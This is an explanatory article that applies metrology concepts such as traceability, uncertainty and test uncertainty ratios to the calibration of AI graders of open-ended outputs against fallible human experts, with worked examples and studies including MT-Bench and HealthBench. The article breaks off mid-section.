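# Calibrating AI graders of open-ended outputs without a primary standard

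## How calibration normally works, and where an AI grader's chain ends

An AI grader is an AI model that scores or labels an AI system's open-ended outputs, such as essays, summaries, medical advice or research plans. These outputs have no answer key, because two good answers to the same question may share hardly a sentence. Human experts can judge them, but expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers have a model do most of the grading and check its grades against those of experts on a sample.

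The check is a calibration in the sense used in metrology, the science of measurement. It compares an instrument's readings with a reference of stated uncertainty so that people can interpret or correct the readings. (Machine learning also uses "calibration" for a different thing, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.) An ordinary instrument is calibrated against a reference that was itself calibrated against another, and the chain ends in a primary standard, a reference whose value does not come from comparison with another standard of the same quantity. An AI grader's chain ends in experts who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

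In a hypothetical but typical case, someone asks a health service's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot writes a 400-word reply. A second model grades the reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which requires that the reply contain no false statements, be suitably cautious, and not harm a patient who follows it. The grader passes the reply. A manager asks how the team knows the grader is any good. The team explains that three physicians graded 200 earlier replies, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 170 of them, or 85%. The manager then asks how good the physicians are. The team can report how often the three agreed, but that doesn't show they were right, and the team has nothing more reliable to check them against.

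### From a workshop balance to the Planck constant

A workshop that owns a balance can pursue the manager's second question several steps further. To calibrate the balance, a technician puts a 1 kg test weight on the pan. The weight's certificate gives its mass and the uncertainty of that mass. If the balance reads 12 mg too high, the technician records the error and subtracts 12 mg from later readings near one kilogram. The technician leaves the mechanism as it was, since calibration does not include adjustment, according to *Words and concepts in Metrology*, a glossary from RISE, Sweden's national metrology institute.

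The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the field's international vocabulary, includes both halves of the technician's work in its definition of calibration (JCGM, 2012). The first step establishes a relation between the values that standards provide and the instrument's readings, with uncertainties on both sides. The second step uses that relation to turn a reading into a measurement result. The committee notes that people often think of the first step alone as calibration.

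An accredited laboratory compared the test weight with a more accurate one, which a national metrology institute had compared with a still more accurate one. The institute's standard takes its value from a worldwide system that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) runs near Paris. Commercial weight classes follow the same hierarchy. At 1 kg, the laboratory supplier ProSciTech lists a maximum permissible error of 5 mg for class F1, 1.6 mg for E2, and 0.5 mg for E1, the class that connects national standards with all less accurate weights.

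A customer who wants assurance about the workshop's weighing is asking for traceability. Under JCGM's definition, a measurement result is traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a reference and each calibration adds to the uncertainty. In *Metrological Traceability*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Possolo, Bruce and Watters stress that only results are traceable, not instruments or laboratories, and that sending an instrument to NIST for calibration does not by itself make its results traceable. For every link, they ask for a clearly defined property, a full description of the measuring system, a result with an evaluated uncertainty, a full specification of the reference, and a programme that monitors both the system and the reference. Even perfect documentation does not show that the final uncertainty is small enough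 for the job.

JCGM defines measurement uncertainty as a non-negative number that describes the spread of values that could be attributed to the measured quantity, given the information used. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee's working groups could not agree on a proposal to define uncertainty instead as the doubt that remains after a measurement. In January 2026 the committee decided to put the next edition, with the old definition, to a six-month vote.

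When metrologists express each uncertainty as a standard deviation, they can combine the contributions by a simple rule, which NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* gives under its everyday name, the root-sum-of-squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

The table applies it to the workshop's kilogram. The top figure is the real uncertainty of the world's agreed kilogram, and the others are round numbers for illustration.

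| Step | Uncertainty the step adds (mg) | Combined uncertainty so far (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed value of the kilogram | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| National standard | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Accredited laboratory's weight | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Workshop's test weight | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| Workshop balance | 2.000 | 2.007 |

The combined uncertainty necessarily grows at each step, but nearly all of the final figure comes from the balance. Removing the top entry would change that figure by about 0.0001 mg, so the workshop can ignore the Planck constant. If the agreed kilogram had an uncertainty of 2 mg, the final figure would be 2.8 mg, and no improvement to the balance could bring it below 2 mg.

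This form of the rule also assumes that the contributions are independent. When errors are correlated, the calculation needs extra terms, called covariances, and in the worst case two errors of 2 mg combine to make 4 mg instead of 2.8 mg. A balance does not acquire errors from the weight on its pan, but a grader whose training data included human judgments may well share the mistakes of the humans who check it.

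### What a primary standard supplies

JCGM allows a primary standard to be either established by a primary measurement procedure or an artefact chosen by convention. Until 2019 the kilogram's primary standard was an artefact, the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder whose mass was one kilogram by definition and therefore had no uncertainty. RISE points out that even if dirt from the air changed the cylinder, its mass would still be exactly 1 kg.

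Since May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency. Laboratories therefore need an experiment to determine the mass of a piece of metal or silicon from the constant. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes two. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force whose size depends on the Planck constant through quantum electrical standards. The X-ray crystal density method uses the constant to find the mass of one silicon atom, then multiplies it by the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. BIPM calls an object calibrated directly by such a method a primary mass standard.

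The workshop at the bottom of the chain gets three things from this arrangement. The first is a definition of the kilogram that doesn't depend on anyone's weighing, so even the best laboratory's result can be wrong. The second is a small, stated uncertainty, which each laboratory works out from the parts of its own experiment. The third is reproducibility, because a laboratory in another country can produce the kilogram again by another method and compare results.

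The results of those comparisons have disagreed substantially. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, recall that in 2017 the eight available results for the Planck constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. In the 2021 comparison, Germany's institute, using a silicon sphere, obtained a value 46.3 µg below the mass scale that BIPM maintains, with a stated uncertainty of 14.2 µg. Canada's institute, using a Kibble balance, obtained a value 3.8 µg above that scale, with a stated uncertainty of 11.2 µg. If the two experiments are independent, the difference between their results has an uncertainty of about 18 µg, so the 50 µg gap was 2.8 times its uncertainty. By 2024 the gap had shrunk to 28 µg, about 1.5 times its uncertainty.

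Because of such gaps, no laboratory yet passes on its own realization of the kilogram, and all of them use a consensus value instead. For 2026, the plain average of the three latest comparisons put the old prototype 14.9 µg below one kilogram. The responsible committee limits any single change in the consensus value to 5 µg to keep it stable, so it set the value at 12 µg below one kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. This value has been in force since 1 March.

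The mass chain also combines the results of disagreeing experts near its top, and someone defending the three physicians could fairly point this out. But the resemblance is limited. The laboratories average their estimates of a quantity that none of them defines. Each states beforehand how far off it might be, so a gap of 2.8 uncertainties is evidence that somebody has overlooked an error. BIPM reports that the laboratories are looking for it and expect to drop the consensus value once they agree well enough. Their dispute is over a few tens of parts per billion. When three physicians split two to one over a chatbot's reply, they have no stated uncertainties to compare the split with, and it may determine whether the chatbot is released or withdrawn.

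### The grader's chain, link by link

Until recently, metrology had little to do with any of this. Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation hardly uses metrology, and that results from different evaluations therefore often can't be compared. On the metrology side, a JCGM working group held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and one of the needs it identified was terminology that both fields recognize. A grader's chain can still be drawn like a balance's. It runs from the grader to a labelled validation set, the consensus grades behind the labels, the individual experts, and finally the written criteria.

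The lowest link, between the grader and the validation set, is an ordinary calibration and can be a good one. The chatbot team has done only half of it so far. An agreement rate of 85% describes how readings and reference values relate, but does not convert a reading into a result. To do that, the team has to split the figure by the grader's verdict. Suppose the grader passed 120 of the 200 replies and failed 80, and the physicians' majority had passed 108 of those 120 and failed 62 of those 80. A "pass" from the grader then means a 90% chance that the majority would pass the reply, and a "fail" means a 22.5% chance. If the grader goes on to pass 600 of 1,000 new replies, the team should expect the physicians to pass about 630 (540 from the grader's passes and 90 from its fails). Possolo and colleagues accept a probability for each category as a proper statement of uncertainty when the property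 is a category and not a quantity, so a result of this form is acceptable in metrology.

The correction holds for one version of the model, one set of instructions and a stream of replies that resembles the 200. A new version is a new instrument. Perrier lists such changes among the things that make AI hard to measure, since reliable measurement usually supposes a system that stays the same between readings. A team can deal with this by recalibrating, as a workshop does when a balance drifts. But the team has predicted only the physicians' verdict, and knowing whether 630 of the replies deserve to pass requires examining the rest of the chain.

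The labeled outputs in the validation set serve the same purpose as the workshop's test weight, because they have assigned values to calibrate against. A label recorded only as "pass" is like a calibration certificate with no stated uncertainty. It is the same whether the physicians voted three to nothing or two to one, so anyone who calibrates against it will treat both results as exact. The team can avoid this particular loss of information by keeping the votes.

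Regrading by a second panel is a useful check on the consensus grades, but it cannot establish that they are unbiased. Suppose three physicians from another hospital grade the same 200 replies under the same rubric, and their majority differs from the first panel's on 30 of them. Without an uncertainty for each consensus grade, the panels cannot tell whether that is an acceptable difference or a sign that one panel is biased. Two mass laboratories can make this distinction, because JCGM calls two results compatible when their difference stays below a chosen multiple of that difference's own uncertainty. Even if the panels agreed on every reply, both could have learned the same mistaken rule in medical school.

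One step up the chain, the individual expert's judgments lack a small stated uncertainty. A physician's consistency is easy to measure by having them grade the same replies again a month later and counting the changes. JCGM calls this consistency precision and distinguishes it from trueness, the closeness of the average of infinitely many repeated measurements to a reference value. A physician who always passes replies that omit a warning about kidney function is very precise, but measuring that physician's systematic error requires a reference that does not come from physicians. Without one, the checklist of Possolo and colleagues cannot be completed past the line that requires a result with an evaluated uncertainty.

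The written criteria are the last link in the chain, and they do not supply an independent definition. "Suitably cautious" does not determine a set of replies the way a fixed constant determines a mass. Experts have to decide what is suitable for a patient on blood-pressure tablets, and they are the same experts whose grades the criteria should be able to correct. Adding detail to the rubric helps up to a point, but someone has to interpret the added words too.

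The three failures are connected, and the one at the criteria matters most. If the criteria determined the right grade without an expert's help, someone could measure how far each expert's grades differ from it, and disagreements between panels would be as informative as those between Germany's kilogram and Canada's. Possolo and colleagues allow that a category can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community accepts, though not to the international system of units. Whether a community of experts can create such a reference simply by accepting it is disputed.

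### Three ways in which a standard can be missing

An output's true grade is the grade it deserves under the stated criteria, if there is exactly one. The complaint that graders have no primary standard can mean that no true grade exists, that one exists but nobody can determine it, or that someone could determine it, but only with great effort. The invented rubric has a criterion for each of these cases.

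"Suitably cautious" is the most likely case where no true grade exists. Two careful physicians may read the same reply, make no mistake, and still disagree because the wording allows both verdicts. This is called rating indeterminacy, and metrology has a closely related concept. JCGM uses "definitional uncertainty" for the part of the uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in any definition, and calls it the practical minimum for any measurement of the defined quantity. In one approach the committee describes, a quantity never has a single true value, only a set of values that fit its definition. That set is negligibly narrow for a mass standard, but for a pass-or-fail grade it may contain both "pass" and "fail". Adding physicians would then give a better estimate of how opinion divides, without bringing it closer to a single answer. A tighter rubric could shrink the range, but the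 team would then be measuring something slightly different.

The criterion about harm is different, because whether a treatment harms patients does not depend on what physicians think. Suppose the reply concerns a rare combination of drugs that no trial has tested and no ethics committee would allow anyone to test. The physicians may all be wrong about whether it harms patients of a certain kind, and nobody can find out. Metrologists can work with an unknowable true value, and on the traditional approach, as JCGM notes, every true value is unknowable in practice. They can do this because they can put limits on how far the true value can be from the measured one. The physicians' spread of opinion does not provide such a limit for the drug combination, and adding physicians averages out only the mistakes that they do not share.

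The remaining criterion is that a reply contain no false statements, and the obstacle there may be mostly money. Two pharmacologists could spend a week tracing each sentence of a four-hundred-word reply to the clinical literature and settle nearly all of them, but no one will pay for that on 200 replies a month. The standard is therefore impractical for routine use rather than missing, which is normal in metrology, where the best standards are too precious to use daily. The old prototype kilogram came out of its vault about once in fifty years, according to Possolo and colleagues. BIPM today uses three of its twelve platinum-iridium working standards once every five years, three more once a year, and the remaining six for everyday calibrations, as Stock and Davidson describe. A team could copy this scheme by paying for the week-long check on a few replies, using those to find out how often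 ordinary physicians miss a false statement, and including that result and its uncertainty in the grader's calibration.

Much of the disagreement about what should stand at the top of a grader's chain arises because people have different criteria of this kind in mind. Someone thinking of caution will want to keep the whole range of acceptable grades, or fix one grade by agreement and say so openly. Statistical methods that infer a hidden true grade from several raters' votes make sense only if a true grade exists. Someone thinking mainly of false statements will want to rely less on opinion and have the statements checked.

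## How errors in the reference limit what calibration can show

Errors in the reference would limit the chatbot team's calibration even if every reply had one true grade. Suppose one physician supplies the reference for the criterion that a reply contain no false statements, where a true grade is most plausible. The physician's accuracy, h, is the share of the physician's verdicts that match the true grade, and the grader's accuracy, g, is defined the same way. The team can observe neither h nor g, only agreement, A, the share of replies on which the physician and the grader give the same verdict.

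With only two verdicts available, physician and grader agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share hg of the replies and both are wrong on a share (1 − h)(1 − g), so

A = hg + (1 − h)(1 − g)

The formula also assumes that the grader and the reference are each about as accurate on replies that should pass as on replies that should fail. With more than two grades, the second term is smaller because two wrong grades can differ.

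If the physician is right 85% of the time, a perfect grader agrees with the physician on 85% of replies, and every disagreement is the physician's mistake. A grader that copies the physician, mistakes included, agrees on 100% of replies but is right on only 85%. The formula does not apply to this grader because its errors are not independent of the physician's. A team that picks the grader with the higher agreement will pick the copy over the perfect grader.

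Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general form of this reversal. If each yes-or-no classifier in a set is right wherever the reference is right and on some further cases too, scoring them against the reference exactly reverses their true order, because every further case that a classifier gets right counts as an error. The effect is weaker among real models but still large. When they replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, the order of the ten best models changed substantially.

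### Working back from agreement to accuracy

A team that knew the physician's accuracy could solve the formula for the grader's:

g = (A + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

Suppose agreement is 74.5%, which is what two independent raters produce when each is 85% accurate. The same rate results if the physician is 80% accurate and the grader 91%, or if the physician is 90% accurate and the grader 81%. The grader could therefore be eleven points more accurate than the physician or nine points less. Swapping h and g in the formula leaves A unchanged, so the team cannot tell from agreement alone which of the two is more accurate.

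Collecting more data does not close the ten-point gap between 0.91 and 0.81. Going from 200 replies to 20,000 only reduces the standard error of the estimate of g, from about 4.4 percentage points to 0.4. When the physician and grader are about equally good, each point by which the team overrates the physician lowers its estimate of the grader by about one point.

The team therefore has to get h from somewhere else. It could run the week-long check on a few replies, or use a statistical method that infers experts' error rates from their votes, though such methods require further assumptions.

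### When grader and expert make the same mistakes

The formula's weakest assumption is that the grader's errors are independent of errors in the reference, because some replies are hard for everyone and the grader may have learned human mistakes in training. Without this assumption, the team can still set limits on the grader's accuracy by counting.

Take 1,000 replies, a physician who is right on 850, and agreement on 745. The physician made 150 mistakes, and there were 255 disagreements. If all 150 mistakes lie among the 745 agreements, the grader repeated every one of them and is right on only 595 replies. If all 150 lie among the disagreements, the grader is right on the 745 agreed replies and on those 150 as well, which makes 895. The grader's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.595 to 0.895. In general it lies between

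A − (1 − h) and 1 − |h − A|

For the chatbot team, whose grader matched the physicians' majority on 85% of replies, h stands for the accuracy of that majority.

| Accuracy of the majority (h) | Grader's accuracy if errors are independent | Grader's accuracy if errors may overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | impossible (1.08) | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
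| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The value in the top row is impossible because a grader with independent errors could not agree on 85% of replies with a majority that is right on only 80%. If the majority's accuracy really is that low, the two must share some mistakes. The same holds whenever agreement exceeds the reference's accuracy. With h at 0.85 and agreement at 0.95, the reference makes 150 mistakes per 1,000 replies but the grader disagrees with it on only 50, so the grader repeats at least 100 of those mistakes and its accuracy is at most 0.90. Developers often rewrite a grader's instructions until agreement stops rising. Once agreement exceeds h, each further gain requires the grader to repeat the reference's mistakes, and a team that does not know h cannot tell when this begins.

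Errors in the reference matter at the agreement rates found in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that report how often a grader agreed with experts, with rates from 0.66 to 0.96 and a median of 0.83. If the experts in the median case were right 90% of the time, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.93. The choice of reference can matter even more. In one of the studies, a grader matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%.

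### Scores on a scale

When grades are numbers, a team can average several experts, though averaging removes only the errors that they do not share. The size of what remains follows from the rule for combining uncertainties, covariances included, which NASA sets out in its handbook on measurement decision risk. Suppose that each of m experts has errors with standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average has m terms of size s²/m² for the individual experts and m(m − 1) terms of size rs²/m² for the pairs, which add up to

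variance of the panel's average = s²[r + (1 − r)/m]

As m grows, the second part shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below rs². The table shows the standard uncertainty of the average, in points on a 100-point scale, for experts who are each typically off by 10 points.

| Experts | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
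| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| No limit | 0.0 | 5.5 |

With r at 0.3, a panel of any size is worth no more than 1/r, or about 3.3, independent experts.

Teams usually report the match between a grader's scores and a panel's as a correlation, and noise in the reference pulls that down as well. Psychologists have long corrected for this with the attenuation formula:

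observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of grader × reliability of reference)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from true differences between the outputs rather than error. A perfect grader's scores contain no error and correlate perfectly with the true scores, so the highest correlation it can show with the reference is the square root of the reference's reliability. If the reference is a panel with a reliability of 0.79, that limit is 0.89.

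That cap is much higher than a typical human rater's score. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) calculates both figures for second-language speaking fluency, with 80 trained raters as the reference. The average of so many raters is very reliable, so a perfect grader could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. One trained rater reached 0.62. A grader could therefore agree with the panel more closely than a single rater does and still be far from perfect.

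It is easy to choose the wrong human benchmark for a grader. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts correlated with one another at only 0.158, and the grader's correlation with the experts' average was well above that. But an average contains less noise than any one expert's scores, so an expert would also correlate more strongly with it. On the standard formulas, an expert from this panel should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen, and a grader has to beat that figure before the comparison counts in its favour. Nearly all the scores were also close to the top of the scale. When outputs barely differ in quality, most of the variation in scores is error, and correlations fall even if the raters are careful.

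A more serious problem is that teams can't observe reliability directly. They estimate it from how well the experts' scores correlate with one another, and shared errors raise that correlation just as true differences between outputs do. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across outputs, and that three experts grade the outputs with the partly shared errors in the table. A perfect grader would correlate with the experts' average at 0.81. The team would treat everything the experts have in common as true, calculate a cap of 0.92, and conclude that the perfect grader fell short. A grader with the same shared errors as the experts could reach 0.92.

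Real panels can differ in what they consistently measure, as Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary under the same instructions. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's 0.83. A grader built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, correlated at 0.57 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowd. Correcting for attenuation changes these to 0.64 and 0.03, so the panels' unreliability does not explain the gap.

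A weak grader doesn't explain this either, since the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores just as badly. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their scores depended partly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, so they apparently weren't measuring what a developer comparing summarizers wants to know.

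The experts graded in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. A standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. They may have corrected their own mistakes or adopted one another's, and agreement would rise in either case, so Narayanan does not conclude that they were right.

### Why calibration laboratories ask for four to one

Calibration laboratories have a rule of thumb for how good a reference must be. The American standard ANSI/NCSL Z540.3 (2006) applies it where a laboratory cannot practically compute the risk of accepting a faulty instrument. The laboratory must then keep a test uncertainty ratio of at least 4 to 1. For an instrument with a permitted error of ±L, NASA gives the ratio as

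test uncertainty ratio = L / U₉₅

where U₉₅ is twice the standard uncertainty of the calibration. If the workshop in the previous section allowed its balance an error of ±4 mg, the test weight's uncertainty of 0.169 mg would give a ratio of nearly 12 to 1.

Mimbs, in *Conformance Testing*, a 2010 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, traces the 4 to 1 rule to Jerry Hayes, who worked on the US Navy's calibration programme in the 1950s. Industry had commonly asked for 10 to 1. Hayes's work linking such ratios to the probability of a wrong decision, which was tedious to calculate with the computers of the time, led to 4 to 1. Mimbs also calculates how large a measured error a laboratory can accept and still be 95% confident that an item is within tolerance. The limit is 91.5% of the tolerance at 10 to 1 and 78.9% at 4 to 1. At 1 to 1, the laboratory can accept only a measured error of exactly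 zero.

Suppose a team wants to show that a grader's scores are as good as an expert's, and that an expert is typically off by 10 points. About 95% of the expert's scores fall within 20 points of the true score, so ±20 is a fair tolerance for the grader. If one expert is the reference, U₉₅ is also 20, and the ratio of the tolerance to the reference's uncertainty is 1 to 1. To reach 4 to 1, the team needs a reference with a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points, which means averaging the scores of 16 experts with independent errors for each output. If the experts' errors have a correlation above 1/16, no number of experts is enough, and at a correlation of 0.3 the ratio never exceeds about 1.8 to 1.

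If the team cares only about the grader's average error over thousands of replies, independent errors in the experts' grades matter little because they cancel out. A leniency that all the experts share does not cancel, so a grader with the same leniency would appear to have an average error of zero.

The rule is crude, and NASA recommends against using it if a laboratory knows anything about how likely its instruments are to be in tolerance before calibration. If every instrument that arrives is already in tolerance, the risk of accepting a bad one is zero whatever the ratio. A poor ratio therefore means that the calibration can do little to show that a grader is good, but it isn't evidence that the grader is bad.

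The ratio also depends on an honest statement of uncertainty, which expert panels usually lack. When American laboratories changed how they calculated uncertainty in the 1990s, many reported uncertainties fell by half or more, which raised the ratios. Song (1997), in *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio*, points out that many institutions' measurements had not improved.

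### What correct labels can buy

A team can also give up certifying the grader and use expert labels only to correct its results, as the chatbot team did when it turned 600 passes into an expected 630. Dorner and colleagues ask how much expert labour such corrections can save. They study a method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the grader's pass rate on a large set of outputs without labels, and adds the average difference between label and grader's verdict on a small labelled set:

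estimated pass rate = grader's average on the large set + average of (label − grader's verdict) on the small set

The estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the grader is. A refined version weights the grader's verdicts by how informative they are, so with the best weight, an uninformative grader does not make the estimate worse.

How much a grader can reduce the number of labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true grades. Even with unlimited verdicts, an estimate from n labels can be at most as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) labels without the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using the same labels and verdicts can do better, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimates.

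Their main theorem concerns new models that are at least as good as the grader. It assumes pass-or-fail grades, correct labels, and a grader whose agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. Under these conditions ρ² is at most one half, so the grader reduces the number of labels needed by at most half. They prove this by writing ρ² in terms of the agreement rate, the model's pass rate and the share of bad outputs that the grader catches, then checking every point where ρ² could be largest. ρ² comes closest to one half when the grader catches every bad output and both the agreement rate and the pass rate approach 100%.

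Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 replies deserve to pass, and that the grader agrees with the labels on 900 of the 1,000. The grader has then made 100 mistakes. If it catches all 100 bad replies, its mistakes are all good replies that it failed, so half of its 200 fails are false alarms. If it misses some bad replies, the proportion of false alarms is no lower. When it catches them all, ρ² is 0.44 and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the grader, so a job that needs 1,000 labels without the grader needs about 556 with it.

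A grader that is better than the model it grades can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or when a developer has plenty of data to train a specialized grader.

The experimental results mostly stayed under the limit of two. On MMLU, each label was worth less than two except when the strongest models of 2024 graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the value of a label with GPT-4 as grader came close to two for some models but did not exceed it. The limit also held on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects helped little. With Claude grading the somewhat weaker GPT-4, a label was worth more than two in only six subjects.

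Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a different correction. This correction separately estimates how often the grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. They had eight models grade one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Using the grader required fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a test that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many labels as direct checking. Collecting more automated verdicts does not solve this, because the uncertainty about the grader's error rates comes from the human labels.

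Both studies used mainly multiple-choice questions, where judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. With open-ended outputs, judging may be easier than answering, but there is no answer key like the one that made the studies' labels correct.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee an accurate pass rate. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 85% agreement can report a model's pass rate up to 15 points too high or too low, so two models may need to differ by more than 30 points before the grader can reliably rank them. A grader can even reach high agreement without distinguishing good replies from bad ones. If 90% of a model's replies deserve to pass, a grader that passes 90% of them at random will agree with the true grades 82% of the time.

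The factor of two thus limits what a team with correct labels can save. The same limit applies when the labels come from fallible physicians, but the team is then estimating the share of replies that physicians would pass rather than the share that deserve to pass. Suppose again that 90% of replies deserve to pass, and that a physician is right on 85% of good replies and 85% of bad ones. The physician will pass 78% of all replies. More labels will make the corrected estimate more precise, but it will settle on 78%, which is 12 points too low.

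### When the human target moves

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows how much a correction depends on the choice of expert. Three trained annotators scored 242 customer-service conversations between people and automated voice agents, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 graded the same conversations. The authors propose correcting each metric by a factor that maps the grader's score to the human one. They did not fit and test such corrections, but their scores show how the factor would change if a different annotator supplied the reference.

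Recovery turn count, the number of turns the agent needs to recover from an error, is one of the unstable metrics. In the telecom conversations where the agent had a fixed description of the user, the three annotators' averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns, while GPT-4.1's score was about 0.22. Dividing each annotator's average by GPT-4.1's score gives correction factors of about 6, 22 and 9. For critical field accuracy, which measures whether the agent got details such as phone numbers right, the factors for the same three annotators are 1.72, 1.48 and 1.65.

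Singh and colleagues rank the metrics by the range of the annotators' scores as a percentage of their average. The range was between 11% and 15% for critical field accuracy, turn efficiency, confirmation recall and user experience, and they expect corrections for these metrics to hold with different annotators. It was 27% for confirmation precision, 46% for recovery turn count and 77% for success after a speech-recognition error. They conclude that the human rubric for those three needs work, since rescaling the grader's scores cannot fix inconsistent human scores. These figures probably make the annotations look more reliable than they are. They compare averages over whole sets of conversations, in which disagreements about single conversations can cancel out, and one annotator's retail scores were identical in all three experimental conditions.

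Even a stable target can be wrong. Confirmation recall, one of the four stable metrics, is the fraction of necessary confirmations that the agent actually requested, so it cannot exceed 1. For the telecom conversations in which the agent had no description of the user, two of the three annotators' scores were 1.059. A correction fitted to either of these annotators would match the other exactly, but it would adjust the grader toward an impossible value.

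## The view that agreement among experts is reference enough

A team can accept that its physicians make mistakes and still defend a grader it has checked only against them. Before the chatbot team had a grader, a physician read each reply, and everyone who used the results accepted that physician's verdict. If the grader agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another, nobody could tell it from a physician by agreement rates alone. It can therefore take a physician's place, and the results deserve as much trust as before.

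This argument does not require a true grade. Universities award degrees and hospitals choose treatments based on expert judgment without a primary standard, and it seems odd to demand more of a grader than of the experts it replaces. The agreement formula also gives the argument some support. If the physicians are equally accurate and all errors are independent, a grader that agrees with them as often as they agree with one another is exactly as accurate as they are. The team can establish this without knowing how accurate the physicians are.

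### MT-Bench and the claim of parity

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence for this view. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

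Both figures leave out ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Including them, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, lowers agreement between GPT-4 and humans by almost 20 points, to 66%, and agreement among humans to 63%. GPT-4 still agrees with humans at least as often as they agree with each other. The rate also depends on which answers people compare. Among votes without ties, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. A team can therefore raise its agreement rate by filling the validation set with easy cases.

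When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's judgment. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Like the SummEval experts who saw one another's scores, voters who were willing to change may have noticed a mistake or may have just deferred.

GPT-4 also had a serious weakness despite its parity on average. In a separate test with ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve some problems of this kind when asked directly. Showing GPT-4 its own solution first reduced the failures to 3 in 20. GPT-4 is long out of date, but an overall agreement rate could hide a similar weakness in a newer grader if only a small part of the validation set tests for it.

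### How HealthBench checks its grader

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests the same argument with physicians. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *ClinConsensus* to compare it with their own Chinese benchmark. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for desirable behaviour and negative for undesirable behaviour. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might have written "asks about kidney disease" and given it +7. GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the normalized total of the points.

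To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge the same replies on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply in one conversation. Each judgment is "met" or "not met", and 94.1% of cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

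HealthBench scores the match between GPT-4.1 and the physicians with a measure called macro-F1. Let a be the number of judgments on which both sides say "met", b the number on which both say "not met", and d the number on which they differ. Then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + d) + 2b / (2b + d)]

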